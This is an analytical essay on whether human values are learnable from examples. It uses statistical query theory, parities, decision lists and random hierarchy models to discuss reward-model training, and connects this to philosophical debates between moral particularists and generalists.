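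| Target on 1,000 features | Leap | Tests, one product at a time | Conjectured training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$ | 1 | 2,997 | about 1,000 |
| The same pattern continued to ten features | 1 | 9,955 | about 1,000 |
| $x_1 + x_1x_2x_3$ | 2 | up to 499,501 | about 1,000 |
| $x_1x_2x_3$ | 3 | up to 166 million | about 1,000,000 |

The second row matters most for human values. A judgement that depends on a ten-way interaction could be far easier to learn than one that depends on a three-way interaction, if the ten-way interaction comes with all the intermediate steps.

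The test counts in the table are arithmetic and describe one simple search method. A cleverer learner could test many triples with one query, but by the counting argument it would still need at least about 16,600 correlational queries for $x_1x_2x_3$ at a tolerance of 0.01. The step counts are conjectural, though Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz proved a version of their conjecture for two-layer networks on Gaussian inputs, with a modified training procedure. An earlier proof from 2021 shows that staircase functions are learnable in polynomial time, but it uses specialised networks trained one layer at a time.

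*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* gives a matching lower bound on the number of examples a statistical query learner needs, about a million for $x_1x_2x_3$. The bound makes sense only for a learner that draws new examples as it goes, since a small noiseless sample is enough to identify a parity. Danhofer and colleagues make the related complaint that much of this theory assumes training never uses an example twice. At least one study found that reusing data can completely change how many examples a network needs.

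Few rules on two or three features have no lower steps. Of the ten yes/no rules that depend on both of two features, eight are variants of "and" and "or", in which each feature has a main effect, and the other two are exclusive-or and its opposite. Of the 218 rules that depend on all of three features, only ten have no main effects. Eight of those ten still have two-way terms, such as "approve when all three features agree". The other two are the three-way parity and its opposite.

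This makes parities look like rare exceptions, which is somewhat reassuring, but human values are not a random draw from a list of rules. The main effects of a random rule also shrink as the rule depends on more features. They are typically around 0.025 for ten features and below 0.001 for twenty. Detecting an effect below 0.001 would take over a million examples.

### Random hierarchies, with and without clues

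Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, built an artificial task that separates composition from correlation. Their Random Hierarchy Model generates an input by expanding a label into a short string of high-level symbols, then each of these into a short string of lower-level symbols, and so on for $L$ levels. Every symbol has $m$ interchangeable strings, called synonyms, and the generator picks one at random. For a judgement about conduct, "he humiliated her" might be a high-level symbol, and its synonyms would be the many ways of humiliating somebody. The network receives only the lowest-level symbols and the label.

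The rules that assign strings to symbols are random but fixed, so some low-level strings happen to appear slightly more often under one label than under another. Synonyms appear as often as each other under any given label because they come from the same higher-level symbol. A learner can therefore group strings by how often they appear under each label, replace each group with one symbol, and repeat the process one level up.

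The number of examples this takes follows from comparing signal with noise. Let there be $n_c$ labels and $v$ symbols at each level. Under a given label, about $m^L$ random choices spread over $mv$ possible strings, so the share of any one string varies by a relative amount of about $(m^L/mv)^{-1/2}$. That variation is the signal. Among $P$ examples, about $P/(n_c m v)$ combine a given label with a given string, which gives a relative sampling error of $(P/n_c m v)^{-1/2}$. The signal overtakes the error at

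$$P \approx n_c\, m^L.$$

Cagnetta and colleagues trained deep networks on many versions of the task and found that they needed about this many examples. With eight labels, eight symbols per level, eight synonyms, strings of two symbols, and three levels, the formula gives 4,096 examples, out of 16.8 million possible inputs. The networks began to treat synonyms alike at about the same number of examples, which fits the explanation. Networks with a single hidden layer needed a sizeable fraction of all possible inputs, as did deep networks whose internal features stayed nearly fixed during training.

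They then removed the clues in a homogeneous variant, where every string at every level is equally common under every label, so no low-level feature predicts the label. With two labels, two symbols and two synonyms, this is parity. The researchers trained deep networks whose layers and connections matched the hierarchy. Test error stayed close to chance even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs, most clearly when there were more than two symbols. This is the most direct evidence that composition alone doesn't make a goal learnable, although the inputs were only four or eight symbols long. It also limits a suggestion by Danhofer and colleagues that restricting each layer to a few inputs can guide a network to the right parts, because the restriction here was exactly right and didn't help.

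The standard version now has a proof as well as experiments. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a deep convolutional network, trained one layer at a time using only inputs and final labels, learns the task from roughly $m^L$ examples. Each layer learns to predict the final label from one string at its level. Synonyms lead to the same prediction, so the layer's output groups them, and the next layer can work with the groups. The proof also has to show that small errors in one layer don't grow as they pass through the others.

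The theorem assumes that any two strings that aren't synonyms lead to noticeably different probabilities for the label. It doesn't apply to the homogeneous variant, where those probabilities are identical. Ren and colleagues verify the assumption for certain randomly drawn rules and expect it to hold unless someone designs the rules adversarially. They build the length of the strings into the network, which a developer training a reward model couldn't do. They also don't prove the claim about shallow networks, which rests on experiments and a heuristic argument.

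A hierarchy loses all its clues only if its rules balance exactly at every level, which would be a strange coincidence in rules that nobody designed. But some ordinary rules do balance. Any rule about matching two things, like the rule for the guest's outfit, hides the main effects of both when each comes in two equally common kinds. Human values would be hard in this way only if such rules were stacked several levels deep, over situations that are close to balanced.

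Two further results suggest that learning by stages tolerates a lot of irrelevant input. In *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data*, Tomasini and Wyart (2024) scattered meaningless symbols among the informative ones. With nine meaningless symbols for each informative one, a convolutional network needed about 100 times as many examples as it did without them. With three levels, a network that couldn't reuse weights across positions needed about 1,000 times as many. These factors are large, but they don't grow exponentially with the length of the input.

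Tabanelli, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods*, study targets in which a quadratic function combines intermediate features, so each feature alone hardly correlates with the label. Their method looks for pairs of features. For 100 inputs and ten intermediate features, they predict that learning in stages takes on the order of 100,000 examples, compared with 100 million for methods with fixed features. Their experiments on up to 140 inputs agree with this prediction, but it depends on a conjecture about recovering the intermediate features from data.

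### Do natural tasks have the clues?

*Provable limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2018) argues that complex features of images and sounds correlate with simpler ones. The objects in a photograph correlate with whether the scene is outdoors, which correlates with whether the top left pixel is sky blue. A network with random starting weights probably computes something that already correlates with that pixel's colour, so gradient descent has an initial correlation to build on. The paper presents this as a belief and offers no measurements.

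Cagnetta and colleagues provide some indirect support by applying their formula to CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Assuming three levels and between five and fifteen synonyms, they estimated that a network would need roughly 1,000 to 30,000 examples, which is comparable with what modern networks need. But they chose those assumptions because they seemed reasonable, and the resulting range is wide enough that the agreement isn't very surprising.

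The general success of deep learning is better evidence, but it comes from a selected set of tasks. Engineers keep working on problems where training makes progress and drop those where the loss doesn't fall, so the published record would include few parity-like tasks even if such tasks were common.

Natural inputs also don't guarantee that part of an input will help predict the answer. For example, no patch of a photograph of a large flock predicts whether the number of birds is odd. An optimist can reply that nobody cares whether the number is odd, and that people mostly care about distinctions they were able to learn themselves. Amit Daniely makes a related argument, that human teachers tend to label simple concepts along with complex ones. Both arguments are about how people come to have their goals, which we can't determine from the photographs.

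A harder case for the optimist, from a LessWrong discussion of parity learning, is that some judgements may come from sequential reasoning that returns no partial output. For example, someone might work through ten steps, each dependent on the one before, and stopping after nine would give no hint of the verdict. Composition doesn't help a learner that has access only to the verdict. This is a conjecture about human reasoning, just as Abbe and Sandon's belief is a conjecture about images, and neither comes with data on how often people judge this way.

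*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* tests a task that does have this form. The researchers gave the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model a string of 16 bits. For each position, it had to write a bit of its own choice, followed by the running parity of everything so far. Each running parity depends on just three bits, but random guessing gets the whole sequence right only once in 65,536 attempts. After supervised training on 1,024 examples, the model had learned only the format, and reinforcement learning that rewarded only complete solutions didn't improve it. The researchers then revealed most of a correct solution, had the model finish it, and shortened the hint as the model improved. With this method, it learned the task in under 700 iterations.

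The model and the task were the same in both cases, so learning had failed because the partial results were missing. Danhofer and colleagues show more generally that any efficiently computable function is learnable if training data exist for each of its small parts. Learning a parity of 100 features is then no harder than learning 99 separate exclusive-ors of two inputs. They suggest that ordinary text supplies many such intermediate results, and cite a 2025 study of Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, its internal features first represented Texas and then led to Austin.

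Moral reasoning may be learnable in the same way if people also write down what they think of the intermediate steps. A preference comparison records only which answer the annotator chose, so a reward model would need to get those steps from pretraining or another kind of feedback.

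## Are rules with exceptions hard to learn from examples?

People often write down their judgements as rules with exceptions, in both moral codes and statutes. Learning theorists have studied most forms of these rules, so they can say fairly definitely whether a learner can recover the rule from the verdicts alone.

One rule with an exception is that deceiving someone is wrong unless the person agreed to it beforehand and it harms nobody else. A magician's trick meets both conditions. Suppose that deception, agreement and harmlessness are each present in half of all situations, independently. The blunt rule "deception is wrong" then gives the wrong verdict only when all three are present, so it is right 7/8 of the time. A learner that has found the blunt rule can look at deceptions alone. Deceptions without prior agreement are always wrong, and those with it are wrong half the time, so agreement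 clearly matters. The same comparison shows that harmlessness matters too.

With the three features as $a$, $b$ and $c$, each $+1$ or $-1$, and $+1$ for the verdict "wrong", the rule is

$$f = \tfrac14\,(3a - 1 - b - c - ab - ac - bc - abc).$$

Every feature and every product of features correlates with the verdict, so this is a staircase with a leap of one.

An exception that requires several conditions at once always leaves a trace like this. Suppose a fraction $p$ of deceptions are acceptable. Deceptions that lack a required condition are never acceptable, so among those that have it, the acceptable fraction is at least $p$. The gap between the two groups is therefore at least $p$ for any distribution of inputs. With ten independent conditions, each present half the time, the gap is 1/512, which is hard to detect, but a learner that misses the whole exception is wrong about only one deception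 in 1,024.

### Defaults with ordered exceptions

Legal rules often have exceptions to their exceptions. Here is a simplified version of the common-law rule on contracts with children:

1. If the other party lied about the terms, the contract is not binding.
2. Otherwise, if it is for necessities such as food, it is binding.
3. Otherwise, if the signer is under 18, it is not binding.
4. Otherwise, it is binding.

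Rivest (1987) introduced this form to learning theory in *Learning Decision Lists*. A decision list is a sequence of conditions, each with a verdict. The first condition that holds determines the verdict, and the last line gives a default for when none holds. In a $k$-decision list, each condition combines at most $k$ features, or their absences, with "and". The contract rule needs only one feature per line, and so does the deception rule: acceptable if there is no deception, otherwise wrong if there was no agreement, otherwise wrong if it harms someone else, otherwise acceptable.

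Other common kinds of rule have standard names too.

| How the rule reads | Name in learning theory |
|---|---|
| Wrong if any of these combinations is present | DNF formula (disjunctive normal form) |
| Allowed only if every requirement holds, each in one of several ways | CNF formula (conjunctive normal form) |
| A flowchart of yes/no questions | Decision tree |
| A default with ordered exceptions | Decision list |

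Rivest proved that the first three forms all convert into $k$-decision lists if each combination or requirement involves at most $k$ features and each path through the flowchart has at most $k$ questions.

The simplest rule to learn is a list of features, any one of which makes a situation wrong. Blum (2022), in *Learning from noisy data, intro to SQ model*, describes a learner that uses one query per feature to estimate the share of situations that have the feature and are still acceptable. This share is zero for a feature on the list, so the learner keeps every feature whose estimated share is close to zero. Like other methods that rely on averages, it can be adapted to tolerate random labeling errors.

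A learner builds a decision list over several rounds. For each candidate condition, it estimates how often the verdict is "wrong" among situations that meet the condition and that no earlier line has settled. Kearns, in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries*, notes that such a conditional frequency is a ratio of two ordinary queries. When a condition covers a noticeable share of situations and nearly all of them have the same verdict, the learner adds it as the next line and repeats the process on what remains. A suitable condition always exists, because the first line of the true list that still covers a noticeable share of the remaining situations gives nearly all the situations it covers the same verdict. Kearns states that Rivest's algorithm has a statistical query version like this, though he works out the details only for rules of the form "all of these features".

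With 100 features and at most two per condition, there are 20,001 candidate conditions, so learning a 20-line list requires estimating about 400,000 conditional frequencies. Allowing three features per condition raises the number of candidates to 1.3 million, and allowing ten raises it to about $1.9 \times 10^{16}$. For any fixed limit $k$ on features per condition, the number of candidates grows only polynomially with the total number of features, which is why theorists consider lists with short conditions efficiently learnable. However, the procedure is designed specifically for this task, so it proves that averages contain enough information to recover the list, but not that gradient descent on a neural network would recover it.

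### Rulebooks that contain a parity

Rules of this kind become hard when their conditions can get longer as the number of features grows. In *Weakly Learning DNF and Characterizing Statistical Query Learning Using Fourier Analysis* (1994), Blum, Furst and colleagues studied DNF formulas and decision trees whose size is polynomial in the number of features $n$. They proved that on uniform inputs these classes have a statistical query dimension of $n^{\Omega(\log n)}$, which grows faster than any polynomial, so no efficient statistical query learner can do even slightly better than chance on them.

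The proof works because a rulebook can express a parity case by case. Over three features, "wrong when an odd number are present" takes four clauses: an act is wrong if it has all three features, or only the first, or only the second, or only the third. A parity over $\log_2 n$ features takes $n/2$ clauses, so the rulebook's size is polynomial in $n$. A decision tree can express the same parity by testing each feature in turn.

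For 1,024 features, $\log_2 n$ is ten. There are about $3.3 \times 10^{23}$ ways to choose the ten features, so by the counting argument a learner needs at least $3.3 \times 10^{19}$ correlational queries at a tolerance of 0.01. But the rulebook has 512 clauses of ten conditions each, all about the same ten features, and changing any one of those features in any situation reverses the verdict. Few human codes look like this. A tax code may have thousands of clauses, but they concern many different facts, and a fact that counts against someone in one clause usually counts against them in others. This is an impression of how codes read, not a survey of statutes.

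Shorter rulebooks have patterns that are easier to find. Blum, Furst and colleagues also showed that for a DNF formula with $s$ clauses on uniform inputs, either a constant verdict is right at least two-thirds of the time, or some parity over at most $\log_2(3s)$ features has a correlation of at least $1/(3s)$ with the verdict. For a 20-clause rulebook, the second case gives a parity over at most five features with a correlation of at least 1/60. With 100 features there are 79 million such parities, so finding the right one could still be laborious, but it is far easier than in the ten-way case.

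The rule takes 512 clauses when it is written without intermediate definitions, but legal codes define terms and use them in later definitions. A code could express a ten-way parity in 18 short clauses by using nine definitions, each true when exactly one of two earlier items holds. Some real rules resemble one of these definitions. American federal courts hear certain disputes only if the parties are citizens of different states, and if there were only two states, that condition would be an exclusive-or. But a ten-way parity would need nine such definitions that build on one another, which seems unlikely in a code that people wrote for other people to follow.

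### An easy default with hard exceptions

The guarantees for decision lists assume that verdicts follow the list exactly, apart from random mistakes. Feldman (2010), in *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability*, showed that learning can become hard without this assumption. Suppose the verdicts can be anything, and the learner only has to do nearly as well as the best rule of the form "all of these features". On uniform inputs, no efficient statistical query learner can guarantee this once the number of features in the rule may grow with $n$. For example, a rule that requires five features agrees with a parity over the same five about 53% of the time, up to swapping the labels, so a learner that always matched the best such rule would also predict the parity better than chance. But the best simple rule in this construction barely beats guessing,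 whereas a code that people live by presumably fits most of their verdicts.

Suppose that a default verdict applies in 99% of situations. The other 1% have a recognisable mark (perhaps the request concerns somebody else's medical records). In those situations, the verdict is the parity of five out of 100 other features, each independently present half the time. The learner doesn't know which five, so there are about 75 million possible goals. The objection that a goal needs 512 clauses doesn't apply here, because each goal fits in an 18-line decision list: 16 lines for the combinations that make an answer wrong, one for the remaining marked situations, and one for the default.

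Any two of these goals agree in every ordinary situation and in half of the marked ones, so they agree 99.5% of the time and have a correlation of 0.99. No two of them are nearly uncorrelated, so the class has a statistical query dimension of 1. Weak learning is trivial, because the default alone is right 99.5% of the time. But to reduce the error from 0.5% to 0.4%, a predictor must have a correlation of at least 0.2 with the true parity within the marked situations. By the counting argument, no single predictor does that for more than 25 of the 75 million candidates.

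The usual dimension misses this difficulty because it compares whole goals, which are nearly identical. Feldman's version first subtracts a guess $\psi$, a function with values between $-1$ and $1$, and then compares what is left:

$$\text{SQ-SDIM}(C,D,\varepsilon) = \sup_\psi\ \text{SQ-DIM}\big(\{f-\psi : f \in C,\ \Pr_D[f \neq \operatorname{sign}\psi] > \varepsilon\},\, D\big).$$

Here $C$ is the class of goals, $D$ is the distribution of inputs and $\varepsilon$ is the error the learner has to reach. For each possible guess, we drop every goal that the guess matches to within $\varepsilon$ and measure the ordinary dimension of the remainders. The definition takes the largest of these values.

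In the example, suppose the guess equals the default in ordinary situations and zero in marked ones. If $\varepsilon$ is below 0.5%, this guess isn't good enough for any of the 75 million goals, so none of them drops out. Subtracting the guess leaves zero in ordinary situations and the parity in marked ones. Different parities are uncorrelated, so the dimension rises from 1 to at least 75 million. A set of goals can therefore have a low statistical query dimension even when its exceptions are as hard to learn as a parity.

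By Feldman's theorem, if it takes $d$ queries to find some trace of every remainder at error $\varepsilon + t$, a learner with tolerance $t$ needs at least $d - 2$ queries to reach error $\varepsilon$. The marked situations make up only 1% of the total, so they can't change any answer by more than 0.01. At a tolerance of 0.01, the answers could therefore leave them out, and no number of queries would help. At a tolerance of 0.001, getting below 0.4% error takes at least about 750,000 queries, and at 0.0001, getting below 0.49% takes at least about 7,500. With 10,000 features to choose from, that last figure rises to $8 \times 10^{13}$, although the decision list still has only 18 lines.

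The theorem's two error levels differ only by the tolerance, which is why Feldman describes the theorem as preserving accuracy. He contrasts it with Szörényi's characterisation, whose lower bound is off by a factor of two in the error. Here, that gap would leave open whether the learner could easily reach errors between 0.25% and 0.5%.

If the learner recognises the marked situations, it can average over those alone. A million examples include about 10,000 marked situations, enough for a tolerance of 0.01 among them and 0.0001 overall. The problem is then an ordinary five-way parity over 100 features, with the same minimum of about 7,500 queries. If the conjecture about gradient descent on such parities holds, training would take around 100 million steps, even if every training example were marked.

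A reward model makes a similar subtraction during training. Adding the two terms of the Bradley–Terry gradient gives

$$-\nabla L = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[(y-\psi)\,\nabla\Delta], \qquad \psi = 2\sigma(\Delta)-1,$$

where $\psi$ is the model's current prediction, rescaled to lie between $-1$ and $1$. Once the model predicts the default confidently, $y-\psi$ is close to zero in ordinary situations and the remaining signal comes from the marked 1%. Annotators who disagree about ordinary situations weaken this effect, because their disagreement keeps $y-\psi$ away from zero and adds noise to every batch.

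Boosting, a standard way to turn a weak learner into a strong one, doesn't solve the problem. It retrains the weak learner with more weight on the examples that earlier versions got wrong. Reyzin explains that boosting with statistical queries works only if weak learning is possible under every distribution of inputs. In this example, the extra weight would fall on marked situations, where the goals are plain parities and weak learning fails.

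Assuming that considerations always count in the same direction excludes parities, because another reason against an act then never makes it acceptable. Rules that satisfy this assumption are called monotone. Feldman cites results that monotone rules are easy to learn weakly on uniform inputs but take exponentially many examples to learn strongly. With 100 features, for example, about 8% of situations have exactly 50 present. Adding features to one of these situations never produces another, so a monotone rule can assign them any verdicts. If those verdicts are arbitrary, a learner that has seen only a small fraction of the $10^{29}$ situations gets about half of the rest wrong, for an overall error of about 4%. This example is less relevant to people than the parity example, because no human mind could store $10^{29}$ separate verdicts, while the parity's five features can be specified in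 about 26 bits.

This parity, like other small ones, would be easier to learn if the inputs were uneven. If each of the five features is present in three out of four marked situations, each has a main effect of about 0.05 within those situations. Around 450 marked examples, or 45,000 examples in total, reduce the sampling error to that size, and a few times as many would be enough to detect the relevant features.

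An ordinary accuracy test would probably not reveal that a model had learned only the default. If 80% of the test labels are correct and the errors are random, a perfect model scores 80% and the default-only model scores 79.7%. The sampling error on 10,000 comparisons is 0.4 percentage points, larger than the difference. On a test set made up entirely of marked situations, the two models would score 80% and 50%, but a developer would need to know which situations are exceptional to build that test set. The 0.5% of situations that the default-only model gets wrong would matter much more if later training pushed another model towards them.

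## Do moral philosophers describe values that no single feature predicts?

Some moral philosophers, called particularists, deny that moral judgement depends on rules, even rules with exceptions. Their opponents are called generalists. Particularists collect cases where a familiar reason no longer counts or counts the opposite way, so their work might describe values that no single feature predicts. Their cases show that moral features interact. But the correlations a learner finds between features and moral judgements depend on how often each kind of case occurs, which the philosophical arguments mostly don't establish.

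### Reasons that change sides

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, bases his position on the holism of reasons, the view that a reason in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason on the other side (*Moral Particularism*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. If an act is illegal, that usually counts against it, but it can count in the act's favour when someone is protesting against that law.

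Pleasure is another common example, since enjoyment usually makes an act better but a torturer's enjoyment makes torture worse. Suppose that pleasure counts in favour of an act in 90% of contexts and against it in 10%, that half of the acts in every context give pleasure, and that nothing else matters. A learner that ignores the context and approves of whatever gives pleasure is then right 90% of the time. Let $x$ be $+1$ if the act gives pleasure and $-1$ if not, and let $c$ be $+1$ in contexts where pleasure counts in favour and $-1$ where it counts against. The verdict is $y = cx$, so

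$$\mathbb{E}[xy] = \mathbb{E}[c] = 0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8.$$

This verdict is a parity of two features, but it is easy to learn because one kind of context is much more common than the other. The main effect of pleasure disappears only when the two kinds of context are almost equally common.

| Contexts where pleasure counts in favour | Correlation with the verdict | Examples needed to detect it, roughly |
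|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 | a handful |
| 60% | 0.2 | 25 |
| 51% | 0.02 | 2,500 |
| 50% | 0 | no number is enough |

Holism is a claim about what is possible, so it doesn't specify any of these percentages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) explains that holists think any reason could work differently in another case, even if some reasons in fact work the same way every time. A single drugged observer is enough to establish holism about appearances, even if looking red and being red have a correlation of nearly 1.

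In many of the standard examples, a feature stops being a reason for an act without becoming a reason against it. Wiping a torturer's brow is considerate, but Dancy thinks that this doesn't count in favour of doing it. *Moral Particularism and the Role of Imaginary Cases* (Nate Jackson, 2016) recounts another of Dancy's examples, in which someone learns that a book they borrowed was stolen, so having borrowed it is no longer a reason to return it. Cases like these can weaken a feature's main effect, but they can cancel it only if they cover every context. If half of all borrowed books were stolen, and returning a book was right half the time for those and always right for the rest, "return what you borrow" would still be right 75% of the time.

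Reversals could make pleasure a weaker predictor of the verdict if they accumulated. Suppose ten independent circumstances can each reverse the significance of pleasure, so that the verdict is a parity of eleven features. If each circumstance occurs in 10% of situations, pleasure still has a correlation of about 0.11 with the verdict. If each occurs in 30% of situations, the correlation falls to about 0.0001, and a learner would need around 90 million examples to detect it.

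In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), the generalists Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith describe a case with two reversals. An act seems wrong because it breaks a promise. It seems right once we learn that it saved a life, and wrong again once we learn that it also cost many more lives. These facts override one another in a fixed order, like the lines of a decision list. The many deaths reverse the verdict only if the act saved a life, because otherwise the act was already wrong. In a parity, each fact would reverse the verdict whatever else was true. If one broken promise in 20 saves a life, and one in 20 of those costs many more lives, the rule "breaking a promise is wrong" gives the right verdict about 95% of the time.

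### One comparison and the average of all comparisons

Philosophers often test whether a feature matters by comparing two cases that differ only in that feature. In 1975, James Rachels compared two men who would each inherit money if a young cousin died. One drowns his cousin in the bath. The other plans to do the same, but sees his cousin slip and hit his head, and watches him drown. The two men seem equally bad, so Rachels concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die.

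Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, objects that this inference assumes that a feature which makes no difference in one setting makes no difference in any. That would be true if the verdict were a sum of separate contributions, but reasons could combine in other ways. For example, one factor might multiply another, so that killing is much worse than letting die in most settings but no worse in self-defence. Frances Kamm makes the same point more generally in her principle of contextual interaction, which holds that a property's effect can depend on the other properties present.

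Let $f(x,z)$ be the verdict, where $x$ is the feature under test and $z$ is everything else about the situation. If $x$ and $z$ are independent, then

$$\text{main effect of } x = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_z\big[f(+1,z)-f(-1,z)\big].$$

The difference inside the brackets is what a philosopher measures by comparing two cases in one setting, and the main effect is half the average of that difference over all settings. Kagan and Kamm argue that the difference varies between settings. For the main effect to be zero, the difference would also have to have opposite signs in different settings and average to zero. Settings where killing and letting die are equally bad shrink the average without making it zero. Rachels thought that letting die is worse in some settings, since a lethal injection can be kinder than a slow death. But these settings would have to be common enough, or the difference in them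 large enough, to cancel all the settings where killing is worse.

*The Significance of Value Additivity* gives everyday examples of what G. E. Moore called organic unities, wholes whose value isn't the sum of the values of their parts. A knife and fork are far more useful together than either is alone. Suppose having neither is worth 0, having one is worth 1, and having both is worth 10. A knife then adds 1 without a fork and 9 with one, or 5 on average if half of all diners have a fork. So the knife has a large main effect as well as a large interaction with the fork. Another example, tasty ingredients that combine into a disgusting dish, is closer to what a hard target needs, because an ingredient that ruins as many dishes as it improves has no main effect.

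Schwarz, in *Is value additive?*, defends the view that a thing's total goodness is the sum of the goodness of its features, starting from things a person desires for their own sake, such as being free from pain. Whether additivity would help a learner depends on what counts as a feature. If products of features also count, then any function of yes/no features is a weighted sum of features, and a ten-way parity is such a sum with only one term.

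Some generalists answer Dancy in a similar way, by making the context part of the reason. The reason to act then becomes "I promised freely, to do something innocent", and so on, rather than just "I promised". One worry is that such large reasons would seldom recur. A learner would have the same problem if it treated each complete description of a case as a separate reason. With 20 yes/no features there are about a million such descriptions, and the learner would need an example of nearly all of them.

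### Codes that are never complete

John McDowell argued in 1979 that a virtuous person knows what to do by seeing situations in a distinctive way, without applying universal principles. He thinks that any code will eventually give a verdict that strikes such a person as wrong. He has also suggested that the cases a moral term covers may have no common "shape" in descriptive terms, meaning that there is no descriptive way to group exactly those cases together, however many examples we list.

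Tsu (2020), in *Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed?*, shows how hard it is to write a moral rule, using promises as an example. Keeping a promise counts in favour of an act, unless someone coerced the promise, but it still counts if they did so to protect innocent people. The rule needs further exceptions for promises to do something immoral, promises the other person has released you from, and foolish promises to yourself. Tsu doubts that anyone could hold all such rules in mind, even if there are finitely many.

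Suppose the list of exceptions never ends, and the most common exception covers 5% of promises, the next 2.5%, the next 1.25%, and so on. No finite code would cover every case, so McDowell would be right. But all the exceptions together cover only 10% of promises, and a learner that had found the first four would judge about 99.4% of promises correctly. A ten-way parity is easy to codify but hard to learn from averages.

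Tsu gives another example, which is closer to a parity. The colour of your shoelaces is normally irrelevant, but it matters if you have promised your girlfriend to wear yellow ones on a date. If half of these promises are for yellow laces and half for white, and people choose their laces independently of what they promised, the colour alone doesn't predict whether they kept their promise. The laces have to match the promise, as the guest's clothes had to match the occasion.

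Generalists can reply that the colour is only a derived reason, which matters because of the promise. "She kept her promise" is then a single feature that usually counts in favour of an act. This reply helps a learner only if its list includes that feature or it can find the match between the colour and the promise by itself. With 100 features, there are 4,950 pairs to test. But Tsu holds that any feature can matter in the right context, so the list may be very long. A list of 10,000 features has about 50 million pairs.

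### Could anyone learn a morality without a pattern?

People learn moral words from a limited number of cases and then apply them to new ones. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that this is possible only because wrong acts share a descriptive pattern that people can pick up.

This argument is persuasive against verdicts that follow no pattern. If each of the million combinations of 20 features had a random verdict, someone who had seen 1,000 of them could only guess the rest. But a parity is a pattern, and a few dozen correctly labelled cases can identify it, so the argument doesn't count against parities. To conclude that simple features predict moral verdicts, we would also need to know something about how people learn.

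Particularists have an account of how people learn. In *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999), Dancy accepts for the sake of argument that we acquire moral concepts from instances, but denies that only a generalist could recognise the similarities between instances. He compares understanding cruelty with understanding the word "and". A competent speaker can follow both "two and two make four" and "the smoke rose higher and higher" without knowing any meaning common to both uses. In the same way, experience of similar cases teaches a person what difference a feature can make, and so what to look for next time.

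Many particularists also accept default reasons. If pain is bad by default, only the cases where it isn't bad need further explanation. This is a claim about explanation, so it doesn't directly imply that pain is usually bad. Ravi Thakral compares moral principles with generic statements, some of which have few exceptions ("mosquitoes have wings") and some of which have many ("mosquitoes carry West Nile virus"). There can be a main effect even when there are many exceptions. If 1% of mosquitoes and no other insects carried the virus, testing a few hundred mosquitoes would probably reveal the difference. So a default that fails most of the time can still be learned from averages, unless the exceptions reverse it often enough to cancel the effect.

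Other particularists explain learning through prototypes, sets of central features that typical members of a category share. Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that "has enough of the central features" is itself a pattern. Tsu objects that they treat this pattern as a list of alternative features, which can't explain why some cases are more typical than others. Whichever side is right, a learner can easily detect prototypes. For example, if there are five central features and an act is wrong when it has at least three, each feature has a correlation of 0.375 with the verdict on uniform inputs.

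Learning by similarity would also fail for a large parity. If someone remembers 10,000 random cases with 100 features each and judges a new case by copying the verdict on the most similar one, the two cases will still typically differ in about 31 features. Copying is right about 64% of the time under the five-feature prototype rule, but only 50% under a ten-way parity. So if people learn mainly from similar cases, as these particularists think, their verdicts can't be large parities over the features they use to judge similarity. This is a stronger reason to expect some simple structure than the generalists' argument from finite experience.

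Dancy suggested that neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without principles, and the philosopher Guarini tried this with a small network. In his cases, Jack or Jill kills someone or allows them to die, with various motives and consequences. He trained the network on 59 cases and tested it on 267. One consequence, freedom from an imposed burden, occurred in 37 cases of killing, all classified as impermissible, and 37 cases of letting die, all classified as permissible. Half the cases with this feature were therefore permissible, but it has no main effect only if half the cases without it were permissible too. If fewer were, freedom from a burden would still count in favour of permissibility.

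Guarini then replaced the action with an input the network had never seen and gave freedom from a burden as the consequence. The network's output was "permissible". When he described a killing without any motive or consequence, the output was "impermissible". He concludes that each feature consistently counted in one direction and only its weight varied. This suggests that a network can handle context without any feature reversing its role. It isn't evidence about how often human reasons switch between counting for and against an action, because Guarini chose the cases and the training verdicts himself. He also gave the network verdicts on partial descriptions as each phrase arrived. Some of his networks couldn't learn from final verdicts alone but succeeded with this extra feedback.

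### Harm as a means and harm as a side effect

Suppose one pilot bombs an arms factory, knowing the explosion will kill ten civilians nearby. Another pilot bombs ten civilians to break the enemy's morale. Many philosophers think the second act is worse because it uses the deaths as a means, whereas in the first they are a side effect. The weapon, the number of deaths and the hope of ending the war are the same in both cases, so none of those features distinguishes the two acts.

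Philosophers construct such pairs to make everything else equal, so in a dataset made only of these pairs, the obvious features would have zero correlation with the distinction. But in everyday life, people use harm as a means in blackmail, torture and armed robbery, and cause it as a side effect through traffic, noise and pollution. If threats or violent contact occurred in 60% of harms used as a means and 10% of harms caused as side effects, that feature alone would classify 75% of cases correctly, assuming equal numbers of each.

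The distinction between harm as a means and harm as a side effect comes closest to a parity when it depends on a match between two people. For example, a robber's plan may depend on frightening either the clerk or the guard, and a shot may injure either of them. The injury can be a means only if it falls on the person the plan depends on. If the plan is equally likely to depend on either person, and the shot is independently equally likely to injure either, then neither fact alone predicts whether they match. But a factory owner's plan doesn't usually depend on affecting the people who breathe the smoke. If the two kinds of harm are equally common, and 80% of side-effect harms come from plans that don't depend on affecting anyone, then asking whether the plan depends on affecting someone correctly classifies 90% of cases.

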